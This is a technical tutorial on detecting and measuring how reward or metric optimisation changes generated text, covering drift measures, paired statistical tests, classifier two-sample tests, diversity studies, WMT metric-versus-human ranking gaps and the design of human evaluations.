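A text can lose its grammar, its accuracy or both. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) measured the two kinds of loss separately. In its experiments, one neural network (the speaker) described one of two pictures, and another (the listener) had to pick the right picture from the description. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model and was then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever the listener chose correctly.

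They call a loss of fluency or grammar *structural drift*. They measured it with the log-probability of the message under a language model that had no access to the picture. *Semantic drift* means that the message no longer describes the picture correctly. They measured it with the log-probability of the message under a model that did have access to the picture, and with the share of the message's single words and three-word sequences that also occurred in human captions.

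| Speaker | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m \mid \text{picture})$ | Single words | Three-word sequences | Human listeners correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 78% |
| After reward training, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 62% |
| After reward training, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 69% |

Without the KL penalty, the speaker wrote messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. All four measures reflected the damage, but the log-probabilities exaggerate it because they are sums over the whole message, which fall as the message gets longer. Perplexity avoids this by averaging over tokens.

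Neither log-probability measures only one kind of drift. An ungrammatical message is improbable with or without the picture, so a low $\log p(m \mid \text{picture})$ does not prove that the message is false. Small errors may also have little effect on either value. Another of the speakers wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to mean the ground, yet that speaker's average log-probabilities were −10.18 and −8.79, not far from those of the captioning model. Checking for false statements requires more specific measures.

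Lazaridou and colleagues also describe *pragmatic drift*, in which the speaker and listener come to give a message a meaning that people would not. In one test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training adjusted both networks, the listener picked the right picture 96% of the time, but people did so only 88% of the time. One message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. No measure of grammar or accuracy would reveal the problem, which is that a reader cannot tell from the sentence which picture is meant.

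### Measuring meaning

A program can check three aspects of meaning fairly directly.

*Entity and number matching* extracts the names, dates and figures from the source and the output and compares them. Precision falls when the generator invents or alters a detail, and recall falls when it omits one. Recall matters more for translation than for summaries, which are supposed to leave details out.

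One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A classifier estimates this in both directions between the source and the output. The output contains something new or false if the source does not entail it, and leaves something out if it does not entail the source.

*Question answering* tests the output with questions that the source can answer. A second model answers them using only the output, and a program compares its answers with those from the source. Scialom and colleagues used a version of this to test summaries, in which a model had to recover a missing name.

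The table shows the results that perfect tools would give for four versions of the committee sentence. The reference is again "the committee postponed the vote on Monday", and the question is "On which day?"

| Output | Names and dates | Reference implies output | Output implies reference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on Monday the committee postponed the vote | match | yes | yes | Monday |
| the committee postponed the vote on Tuesday | wrong day | no | no | Tuesday |
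| the committee postponed the vote | day missing | yes | no | none |
| the committee cancelled the vote on Monday | match | no | no | Monday |

Neither matching names and dates nor asking this particular question shows that "cancelled" is wrong. An entailment check flags the faulty outputs but doesn't show which detail is wrong, so the measures work best together.

If a tool makes mistakes equally often on both models' outputs, the mistakes add about the same amount to both error counts, and a comparison is still useful. But training may change the style in a way that affects the tool. For example, an entailment classifier that often misreads passive sentences would flag more statements as false after a rise in passives, even if the facts had stayed the same. The developer should therefore check a sample by hand, including some outputs that the tool did not flag.

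### A paired test for one feature

Suppose 200 of 500 outputs from the base model contain a passive, compared with 265 of 500 from the optimised model. Chance could account for part of the rise, since sampling the same model twice also gives different counts.

Each input has an output from both models, so the test can look at what happened input by input:

| | Optimised: passive | Optimised: no passive |
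|---|---|---|
| **Base: passive** | 155 | 45 |
| **Base: no passive** | 110 | 190 |

On 345 inputs, the two models agree, and these inputs carry no information about the direction of the change. The other 155 do: 110 outputs gained a passive and 45 lost one. If training had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely. McNemar's test measures how far the two numbers, $b$ and $c$, are from equal:

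$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(110-45)^2}{110+45} = 27.3$$

If nothing had really changed, a value this large would occur about twice in ten million tests. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 200 of 500 with 265 of 500 would give 17.0. Pairing gives a stronger result here because it removes the variation between inputs, some of which tend to produce a passive from either model.

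The size of the change matters as much as the test result. The share of outputs containing the passive voice rose by 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 18 points.

For a numerical feature such as length, the developer can subtract the base model's value from the optimised model's for each input and average the differences. A program then swaps the two models' labels at random within each pair, recalculates the average, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the original average.

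An average can hide a change. If half the outputs became 50 words longer and half became 50 words shorter, the mean length would stay the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions through the largest gap between their cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{base}}(x) - F_{\text{optimised}}(x)\big|$$

*You've Changed* (2025) applies this test to linguistic features of generated text to detect whether someone has modified a model. The usual p-values for $D$ assume independent samples, so swapping labels within pairs is a safer way to compute them for paired outputs.

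### Testing many features

A developer who tests 40 features at the 5% level will get two false alarms on average if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/40, or 0.00125. It limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it can miss real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

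$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{40} \times 0.05$$

and reports the features with the $k$ smallest values. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.0021, 0.0048 and 0.012, and the rest are well above their thresholds. Bonferroni keeps two features. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, because 0.0048 is below the fourth threshold of 0.005 and 0.012 is above the fifth, 0.00625. On average, at most 5% of the features it reports will be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. The rise in passives passes either test easily.

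Averaging all the features into a single test is a poor solution to the problem. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measured 24 features of punctuation, layout and phrasing in four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in human text. For OLMo-1B, the average ratio rose from 8 to 105 after instruction tuning, but the change was not significant (p = 0.26). The changes in the other three pairs were not significant either, and Mahapatra concluded that this kind of training does not make the stylistic divergence worse.

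That conclusion does not follow, because one feature dominates the average. Headings were about 2,100 times as frequent in the instruction-tuned OLMo outputs as in human text, which accounts for about 87 points of the average. A value that extreme makes the features vary so much that even a thirteen-fold rise in their average can fail to reach significance. Testing headings separately, on paired outputs, would avoid this problem.

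### Changes that nobody listed

A list of features covers only the changes that someone expected. A *classifier two-sample test* needs no list. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every text with the model that wrote it.
2. Split the texts at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
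4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.

If both models write the same kind of text, a classifier can only guess which model wrote a text. Its accuracy on $n$ independent test texts then has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of $1/(4n)$. For 400 texts, the standard error is $\sqrt{1/1600}$, or 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 58% is 3.2 standard errors above chance.

An accuracy only slightly above 50% can reflect a noticeable change. In the example with passives, a classifier that labelled every output with a passive as optimised and every other output as base would be right on 265 of the 500 optimised outputs and 300 of the 500 base outputs. Its accuracy would be only 56.5%, although the share of outputs with a passive has risen by a third.

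Small test sets often miss such differences. For a classifier whose true accuracy is $1/2 + \epsilon$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the chance of detecting the difference as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ the significance level. At a true accuracy of 58% and a 5% level, the chance is 94% with 400 test texts but only 48% with 100. Using more texts for testing leaves fewer for training, which may lower the accuracy itself.

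#### How pairing changes the calculation

Both models' outputs for the same input should go in the same part of the train/test split. Otherwise the classifier may learn in training that texts about a certain committee vote come from the base model, and then mislabel the optimised model's text about that vote in the test part. This can push accuracy below 50% and hide a real difference between the models' outputs.

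With the pairs kept together, the 400 test texts come from 200 inputs and are not independent. If the classifier gives both outputs for an input the same label, exactly one label is right, whether or not the models differ. The evidence comes from the inputs where it gives the two outputs different labels, so that both are right or both wrong. If both are right for $r$ inputs and both wrong for $s$, the number of standard errors above chance is

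$$z = \frac{r-s}{\sqrt{r+s}}$$

and its square is McNemar's statistic. An accuracy of 58% means 232 correct labels and 168 wrong ones, so $r - s$ is always 32. If the classifier gives different labels for all 200 inputs, $z$ is 2.3. If it does so for 100 inputs, $z$ is 3.2, the same as for independent texts, and for 50 it is 4.5. The simple formula can therefore overstate the evidence or understate it.

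Shuffling labels is an alternative to a formula. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) mentions it as an option for classifier tests. *ASK-NN* (2026) used it for a different test, based on nearest neighbours, because the standard formula was poorly calibrated on numerical representations of text. For paired outputs, the program should swap labels only within pairs.

#### Finding out what the classifier learned

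In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that could tell the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B apart with 96.8% accuracy. Their main experiments used different prompt collections for base and instruction-tuned models, so differences in subject may explain part of that figure.

They also compared outputs from one unchanged Llama model under different decoding methods. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, and was highest when comparing greedy decoding with ordinary sampling. A result of 58% could therefore come entirely from a difference in decoding settings.

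To find out what differs, the developer can read the texts that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence, or alter the texts and see whether accuracy falls. Sun and colleagues altered the texts when comparing different companies' models. Shuffling the words in each response hardly lowered accuracy, so much of the difference lay in which words the models used. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased the responses, so their content differed too.

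Using several classifiers gives similar information. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, can detect only differences in word frequency, and uses a small transformer to detect grammar and style as well. If only the transformer can tell two models apart, word frequency is probably not the main difference. A classifier given only part-of-speech tags would show whether syntax has changed.

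#### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score for the gap between machine-written and human-written text, and a developer can apply it to the outputs of two models. The program represents every text as a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and counts how often each set of texts falls into each cluster. This gives two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. For every mixture $R_a = aP + (1-a)Q$, it plots the point

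$$\Big(e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R_a)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, R_a)}\Big)$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no overlap score close to 0.

MAUVE summarises the overall difference but can be insensitive to a change in one feature. Suppose there were only two clusters, one for outputs with a passive and one for the rest. A rise from 40% to 53% in the passive cluster would give a MAUVE score of about 0.995, almost the same as for identical distributions, although McNemar's test clearly detects the change. Real clusters would probably separate passives much less cleanly. The score also depends on the number of texts and clusters, and it has no built-in p-value, so a developer should compare it with the score between two sets of base outputs. The classifier test is usually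 more helpful because its accuracy is easy to interpret and its predictions point to particular texts.

### Finding the cause with control runs

A test can establish that passives became more common without showing that the metric caused the increase. Choshen and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can sharpen a model's output distribution whatever the reward, and the training inputs may also have an effect. To separate these causes, the developer trains more copies of the base model, changing one thing at a time.

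A run with an uninformative reward shows what the training algorithm does by itself. The reward can be constant with plain policy gradients, but it must vary under GRPO, where a constant reward makes every advantage zero. Chang and colleagues used random numbers as the reward in their control. Shuffling the real metric scores among the outputs in each group matches the real run more closely, because it keeps the same distribution of rewards but removes their connection to the text. Supervised training on the same inputs and references shows what the model would learn by imitating the references.

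Suppose the runs give these invented results:

| Model | Outputs with a passive, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 200 |
| Reinforcement learning, real scores | 265 |
| Reinforcement learning, shuffled scores | 210 |
| Supervised training on the references | 260 |

About 10 of the 65 additional passives would have appeared without any information from the metric, and the other 55 depend on its scores. Supervised training has nearly the same effect, so the references probably contain many passives, and the metric rewards outputs for resembling them. In that case, changing the references might reduce passives more than changing the metric would. If supervised training had left the number of passives at 200, the metric itself would be the more likely cause.

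The developer should also use McNemar's test to compare the real run directly with the shuffled run. Even if only one of them differs significantly from the base model, their results could be close together, just on either side of the threshold. The developer should also repeat each run with several random seeds, because 500 outputs from a single run cannot show how much training runs vary. The phrases that Pang and colleagues' translators overused, for example, differed from one run to the next.

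### Diversity before and after reinforcement learning

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how several training stages affect the variety of a model's outputs. The researchers used Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after every stage. Each model wrote 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks. The researchers represented each output as a vector and defined semantic diversity as the average cosine distance between outputs for the same prompt.

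Two of the training routes start with supervised training, then use direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) and end with reinforcement learning. The Think route teaches the model to reason before it responds, and the Instruct route to respond directly. A third route applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

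| Route | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's loss of variety came mostly from supervised training, and reinforcement learning slightly reversed it. Comparing only the base model with the finished model would not show this. Averages also hide large effects on single tasks. On school arithmetic problems, the reinforcement stage of the Instruct route removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Both routes' reinforcement stages rewarded answers that a program could verify, so these percentages may not apply to training on BLEU or COMET.

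The result also depends on which kind of diversity is measured, so a claim that training "reduced diversity" is incomplete unless it names the measure. When the models wrote stories, the Think route lowered semantic diversity from 0.54 to 0.20 but raised a length-adjusted measure of word variety from 0.23 to 0.80. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists studies with similarly mixed results. In one by Guo and colleagues, instruction tuning tended to make vocabulary more diverse but syntax and meaning less diverse.

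Reinforcement learning can also change style in opposite directions. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with two rewards for creative writing. Both multiplied a quality score by measures of how much a response differed from the model's other responses and from the base model's. The DGRPO reward measured differences between responses to the same prompt as distances between vectors, while the DARLING reward used a classifier to group responses with the same meaning.

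| Feature | Before | DGRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 260.8 | 22.7 | 410.0 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| Responses with headings | 25% | 0.1% | 46% |
| Responses with lists | 43% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Function-word divergence | – | 0.087 | 0.138 |

The last row compares how often the model used common function words, such as "the" and "of", before and after training. These words reveal little about the subject of a text, so a change in their frequencies suggests a change in style. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint $M$ between them:

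$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

DGRPO cut responses to less than a tenth of their original length, whereas DARLING made them more than 50% longer and doubled the use of lists. Their different ways of measuring diversity may not be the only reason for this contrast, because the two runs also calculated quality differently, and DARLING trained for ten passes through the data while DGRPO trained for two. But reinforcement learning clearly does not push every model towards one style.

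Gude and colleagues examined syntax in more detail by having language models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* headlines and parsing the results with their hand-written grammar. They measured variety partly with the Shannon index, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$ among all constructions. Newer instruction-tuned models used less varied constructions than older base models, and even less varied word types. Human journalists' writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025.

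This comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, because the older and newer models also differ in size and training data. The newer models were given instructions, while the older ones continued a text. The newer models' sentences were also longer, at about 22 to 29 tokens compared with 18 to 20. Running the same grammar on one model's output before and after reinforcement learning would give much better evidence.

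### When a change is a fault

A significant test result shows only that the text has changed. Shorter responses, like those from DGRPO, can be harmless for one input and damaging for another. Asked to name one fighter from the mixed martial arts league UFC, the base model gave a name and a sentence of biography, while the DGRPO model gave just a name and a nickname, which is still a good response. Asked for the coolest unsolved problem, the DGRPO model once wrote "primes + even numbers = infinity", which a language-model judge scored 11 out of 100. Over the whole test set, the judge's average score fell from 90.5 to 77.3, a loss of quality that the drop in length alone could not have shown.

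Text can also improve as it becomes less varied. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, a language-model judge preferred stories from the finished Think and Instruct models to those from the base model more than 97% of the time, even though the finished models' stories were much more alike. This helps a reader who wants one good story but may not help a publisher who needs a hundred different ones.

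When a program can check the answers, researchers can separate a useful loss of variety from a harmful one. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 outputs and then among only the correct ones. On a programming task, 38% of the overall drop in diversity remained when they counted only correct outputs, so most of the drop came from the removal of wrong answers. On a task with exact formatting instructions, 83% remained, so the models had mostly lost variety among correct answers.

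No program can reliably sort translations and summaries into right and wrong. Measures of meaning can flag a wrong date or an invented clause, and a person can confirm the error by checking the source. But comparing the text with the source won't show whether more passives, shorter sentences or more lists make it worse, because that depends on who reads it and what for.

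## Asking people whether the text improved

Whether a change makes the text better, worse or neither depends on its readers, so the developer has to ask people. When careful readers disagree with a metric used to optimise the text, their judgement should normally count for more, because the metric is only an estimate of it. A language-model judge can't replace these readers because, like other metrics, it overrates text selected using its scores.

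A useful test must be able to tell the three outcomes apart at a cost the developer can afford.

### When metrics and people rank systems differently

The WMT translation competition scores many of the same systems with both automatic metrics and professional annotators. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair. In the human evaluation, it won 8 of the 11 pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 9. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the gap between the rankings probably arose because the automatic ranking used COMET, the metric the system had used to choose its outputs by MBR decoding. The metric exaggerated the system's lead, but the system was still good, and no other participant's system did better with the annotators.

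The difference was larger in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that it did considerably worse than the top systems in the human evaluation, where Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 pairs. The organisers suspected that Shy-hunyuan-MT's XCOMET and GEMBA reward had inflated its automatic rank. It was still the best of the constrained systems, which are open models with at most 20 billion parameters.

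The automatic scores already showed signs of a problem. The table gives two systems' scores from the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* for English to Egyptian Arabic. Both judges are language models using the GEMBA-ESA prompt.

| System | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 judge | Command A judge | Automatic place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 1st |
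| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 8th |

All three trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, and both judges favoured Gemini. The organisers gave the five scores equal weight, so the three related metrics largely determined the result. For English to Bhojpuri, they used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the learned metrics work for that language. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 on that measure. This result alone does not prove overfitting, because the system may just translate into Bhojpuri badly.

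The organisers could not afford to have people rate every entry, so they also used the automatic scores to choose which systems the annotators saw, about 18 per language pair. For the others, the automatic rank became the official result. Annotators might therefore never have seen a good system that the metrics underrated.

WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system submitted to that year's competition except broken outliers, though the organisers might also drop the weakest unconstrained systems if there were too many entries. To make this affordable, they planned to use dynamic sampling, in which earlier ratings determine what is rated next. They also planned contrastive annotation, in which raters see several translations of the same text together. Many language pairs would have no human reference, which made the ratings even more important.

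In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from major 2025 conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. They built an annotation tool, also called Pearmut, to make human evaluation easier. Five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to set up a small example with it, so most of the remaining work falls to the raters.

### What raters do

The three main methods ask raters for different amounts of detail.

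| Method | Task | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pairwise preference | choose the better of two unlabelled outputs, or a tie | which version people prefer | the reason, and whether both are bad |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | mark minor and major errors, then give a score from 0 to 100 | where the errors are and how good the whole text is | what kinds of error became more common |
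| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | mark each error with its severity and category | which kinds of error became more common | dull or awkward text with no definite error |

A preference test should randomise the order of the outputs and hide which model wrote each one. Raters also need the source text. Without it, they could not tell, for example, whether a committee postponed a vote on Monday or Tuesday. Even with the source, a rater can choose the smoother text without checking the date, so a fluent but wrong output is most likely to go unnoticed with this method.

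Raters using ESA or MQM have to look for specific errors, which encourages them to compare the output with the source. If they find a wrong date, it receives the full penalty for a major error under MQM, however polished the rest of the text is. Under ESA, the rater chooses the final score and can still be generous to a fluent text. If the rater overlooks the error, the false sentence can get full marks under either method.

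ESA is cheaper because raters do not have to categorise errors. At WMT24, it separated the systems into 37% more distinct groups than the previous method, in which raters gave only a score, and it needed half as many annotations. WMT25 used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two.

Pearmut also supports a faster version of ESA, in which a quality-estimation metric marks likely errors and raters correct the marks. This is risky if the metric was the training target or is closely related to it. The optimised outputs may contain exactly the errors that the metric misses, and raters who rely on its marks may overlook them.

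None of the three methods is good at detecting a loss of variety, because raters judge one text or one pair at a time. A response that begins with "Certainly!" looks fine on its own, even if half of all responses begin that way. To find out whether readers mind, the developer can show them ten outputs from each model and ask which set they prefer.

### Showing several outputs together

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of ESA that shows several translations of the same document on one screen. Raters mark errors in each translation and score it in steps of five points, using written descriptions of what the scores mean. For example, a score between 45 and 60 means that the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. The instructions also cover failures that MetricX often missed. Raters must give zero to a translation in the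 wrong language and mark invented content as a major error.

Professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and one human translator, with one to four translations on each screen. In the table, disagreement is the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Disagreement, in points |
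|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 |

Raters took 31% less time and agreed more closely when they saw three translations on a screen instead of one. They read the source only once for all three, and the translations gave them a common standard. Rankings based on part of the data also matched the full ranking slightly better (a correlation of 0.813, compared with 0.802 for single translations). But individual raters did not become more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by 10.5 points on average, compared with 9.7 for single translations.

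The researchers expected that an error in one translation would help raters notice errors in the others. But raters marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations, and all ten systems got higher average scores when raters saw three translations on a screen instead of one. The raters may have stopped marking trivial errors or missed real ones. We can't tell which, because nobody knows how many errors the translations contained. Contrastive annotation is a good way to compare two models, but the evidence that it finds more errors is weak.

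Zouhar and colleagues also found that showing a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, while position on the screen made little difference. A developer could fill the three places with outputs from the base model, the optimised model and a control model trained on shuffled rewards, in random order.

### How many comparisons a test needs

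Suppose people prefer the optimised output in 55% of the pairs where they have a preference. If the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the required number of untied comparisons is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} = 784$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options. The number rises quickly as the preference gets weaker:

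| True preference | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 49 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Many of the human evaluations of optimised captions and summaries covered only about 50 texts. With one judgement per text, a test of that size can reliably detect a preference of about 70%, and it would easily detect a collapse in readability like the one Scialom and colleagues found. It will usually miss a preference of 55%, so a small improvement or loss could look like no change.

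If raters declare a tie in 30% of cases, the developer needs 1,120 pairs to get 784 untied judgements. With three raters per pair, the developer still needs more than a third as many pairs, because the raters respond to the same text. If their preferences have a correlation of 0.3, three judgements are worth about 1.9 independent ones, so the test would need about 418 pairs and 1,254 untied judgements instead of 784. The developer therefore needs fewer judgements if most pairs are rated once and a small share are rated again to measure agreement.

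Rating both outputs together for each of 784 inputs would take about 24 hours at the speed in Zouhar and colleagues' two-translation test, compared with 34 hours for rating them one at a time. Picking the preferred output without marking errors should be faster.

Scores can reduce the number of inputs needed, because they show how much better one output is. When two translations appeared on the same screen, their scores differed by 14.7 points on average. If the differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 18 points. Detecting an average improvement of three points would then take about 300 inputs.

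The developer should show raters both models' outputs for the same inputs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimated that having people rate two systems on different inputs would increase the variance of the difference between the systems. The average increase ranged from 16% to 181% across six sets of WMT data.

To show that a change is neutral, the developer should decide in advance how large a preference would matter, say five percentage points either way, and then check that the confidence interval excludes preferences that large. A non-significant result alone is not enough. With 784 untied comparisons, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the result. If people prefer the optimised output 51% of the time, the interval runs from 47.5% to 54.5%, so any preference is probably too small to matter. At 53%, it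 runs from 49.5% to 56.5%, and the result is inconclusive. At 54%, the whole interval is above 50%, which is evidence of a gain.

Rare but serious errors need a separate count, because they barely affect an average preference. Even if raters find no wrong dates in 300 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

### Rating more of the doubtful cases

Errors may be more common in outputs on which the metrics disagree, so it makes sense to have people rate more of those. But the results then no longer represent the whole test set, so the developer has to reweight them.

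Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and the metrics disagree on 2,000 of them. Raters compare the two models on 200 inputs from each group, with no ties:

| Group | Share of all inputs | Optimised output preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics disagree | 20% | 40% |
| Metrics agree | 80% | 56% |

The simple average is 48%, which suggests a slight loss. Weighting each group by its share of all inputs gives

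$$0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 56\% = 52.8\%$$

which suggests a slight gain. More generally, each judgement gets a weight of one divided by the probability that the developer selected that input.

The extra ratings make the result for the disagreement group more precise. Its 95% interval is about ±7 points, compared with ±11 if the developer had drawn all 400 inputs at random. The overall result becomes slightly less precise, at ±5.7 points instead of ±4.9. This approach is therefore better for finding faults than for measuring the average preference.

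Weights can matter even when nobody has deliberately chosen difficult cases. In the WMT24 test sets with English sources, social media posts made up 53% of the segments but only about a quarter of the text, because those segments were short. A simple average over segments would mostly reflect how well the systems translated social media posts.

### Combining a few ratings with many metric scores

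Prediction-powered evaluation uses metric scores to make a small human evaluation more precise. People rate both models' outputs for $L$ randomly chosen inputs, and the metric scores the outputs for those inputs and for $U$ others. For each input, let $d$ be the optimised output's human score minus the base output's, and let $f$ be the same difference in metric scores. The estimate of the average human difference is

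$$\hat{\delta} = \bar d_L + \lambda\,(\bar f_U - \bar f_L)$$

where a bar means an average over the inputs with ratings ($L$) or without them ($U$).

Suppose raters score the optimised model 1.0 point higher on 200 inputs. Its lead on the metric is 3.0 points on those inputs and 3.5 points on 800 others, so the rated inputs were probably a little unfavourable to it. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the corrected estimate is 1.0 + 0.4 × (3.5 − 3.0) = 1.2 points.

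A constant bias in the metric cancels out. If training had inflated the metric score of every optimised output by 10 points, the two leads would be 13.0 and 13.5, and the estimate would still be 1.2. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Using the metric alone is much riskier. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA scores without human ratings, only about 30% contained the true difference in human ratings.

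With the best choice of $\lambda$, the share of human ratings saved is

$$\frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $d$ and $f$. This correlation is usually modest. With many unrated inputs, the best metric on each of the six datasets would have saved between 9% and 19% of the ratings, and BLEU between 0.3% and 4%. A saving of 15% would reduce 784 ratings to about 666.

The method's standard test can also be unreliable with small samples. In simulations with 20 rated inputs, it gave false alarms up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A test that randomly swaps labels within pairs, like the one used for text features, kept the rate close to 5%.

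#### What happens when the metric was the training target

Gao and colleagues did not test a metric that had served as a training reward, but the formula shows what to expect from one. Suppose each difference in human ratings, $d$, is a true quality difference plus rating noise, and each difference in metric scores, $f$, is the same quality difference plus metric error. The table uses invented values, with a variance of 1 for quality and 1.5 for rating noise, and assumes many unrated inputs.

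| Effect of training on the metric's error | Error variance | Covariance of error with quality | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 | 16% |
| Inflates every optimised output equally | 1.5 | 0 | 16% |
| Inflates some outputs much more than others | 4 | 0 | 8% |
| Inflates scores most where quality fell | 4 | −1 | 0% |

Overfitting does not bias the estimate, but uneven overfitting can eliminate the savings. A developer therefore cannot rely on savings that someone else measured on ordinary systems. Reusing the value of $\lambda$ from those systems could even make the estimate less precise than one based on the human ratings alone.

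The developer should estimate $\lambda$ from the new ratings. A clearly negative value means that people tended to dislike the outputs whose metric scores rose most. The formula can still reduce the number of ratings needed, because it squares the correlation. A metric that was not used in training will often reduce the number further, and the developer can check this by calculating $r^2$ for both metrics on the rated inputs.

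### Limits of human raters

Some raters answer without reading carefully. If a fifth of judgements are random, a true preference of 55% appears as 54%, and the comparisons needed rise from 784 to 1,225. Pearmut includes tutorials and attention checks, which are items with a known answer. The developer can base these checks on the fault under investigation, for instance by changing a date in an otherwise good output. If raters catch 30 of 50 planted date errors, they probably miss many real ones too. If they then find wrong dates in 3% of the ordinary outputs, the true rate is probably nearer 5%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

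Length can also sway a preference test. The chatbot users in Chang and colleagues' data tended to choose the longer response. Some of those responses were probably better because they were longer, but raters can also mistake length for quality. Suppose two models are equally good, raters choose the longer output 60% of the time, and the optimised output is longer in three quarters of the pairs. The optimised model then wins

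$$0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 55\%$$

of the comparisons, the same result as a real improvement of the size in the sample calculation. To check for this, the developer can calculate the preference separately for pairs where the optimised output is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Here the two figures are 60% and 40%, and their simple average is 50%.

Headings, bold type and confident phrasing can have a similar effect. Removing the formatting before the test helps raters focus on the content, but they then judge a text that users will never see. If formatting is part of the product, it is better to test some pairs with it and some without.

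Even careful professionals often disagree. In the contrastive test, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, while the top two systems' averages were less than a point apart. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about any one output. Each rater should score both models' outputs for an input, so that a strict rater lowers both models' scores instead of only one.

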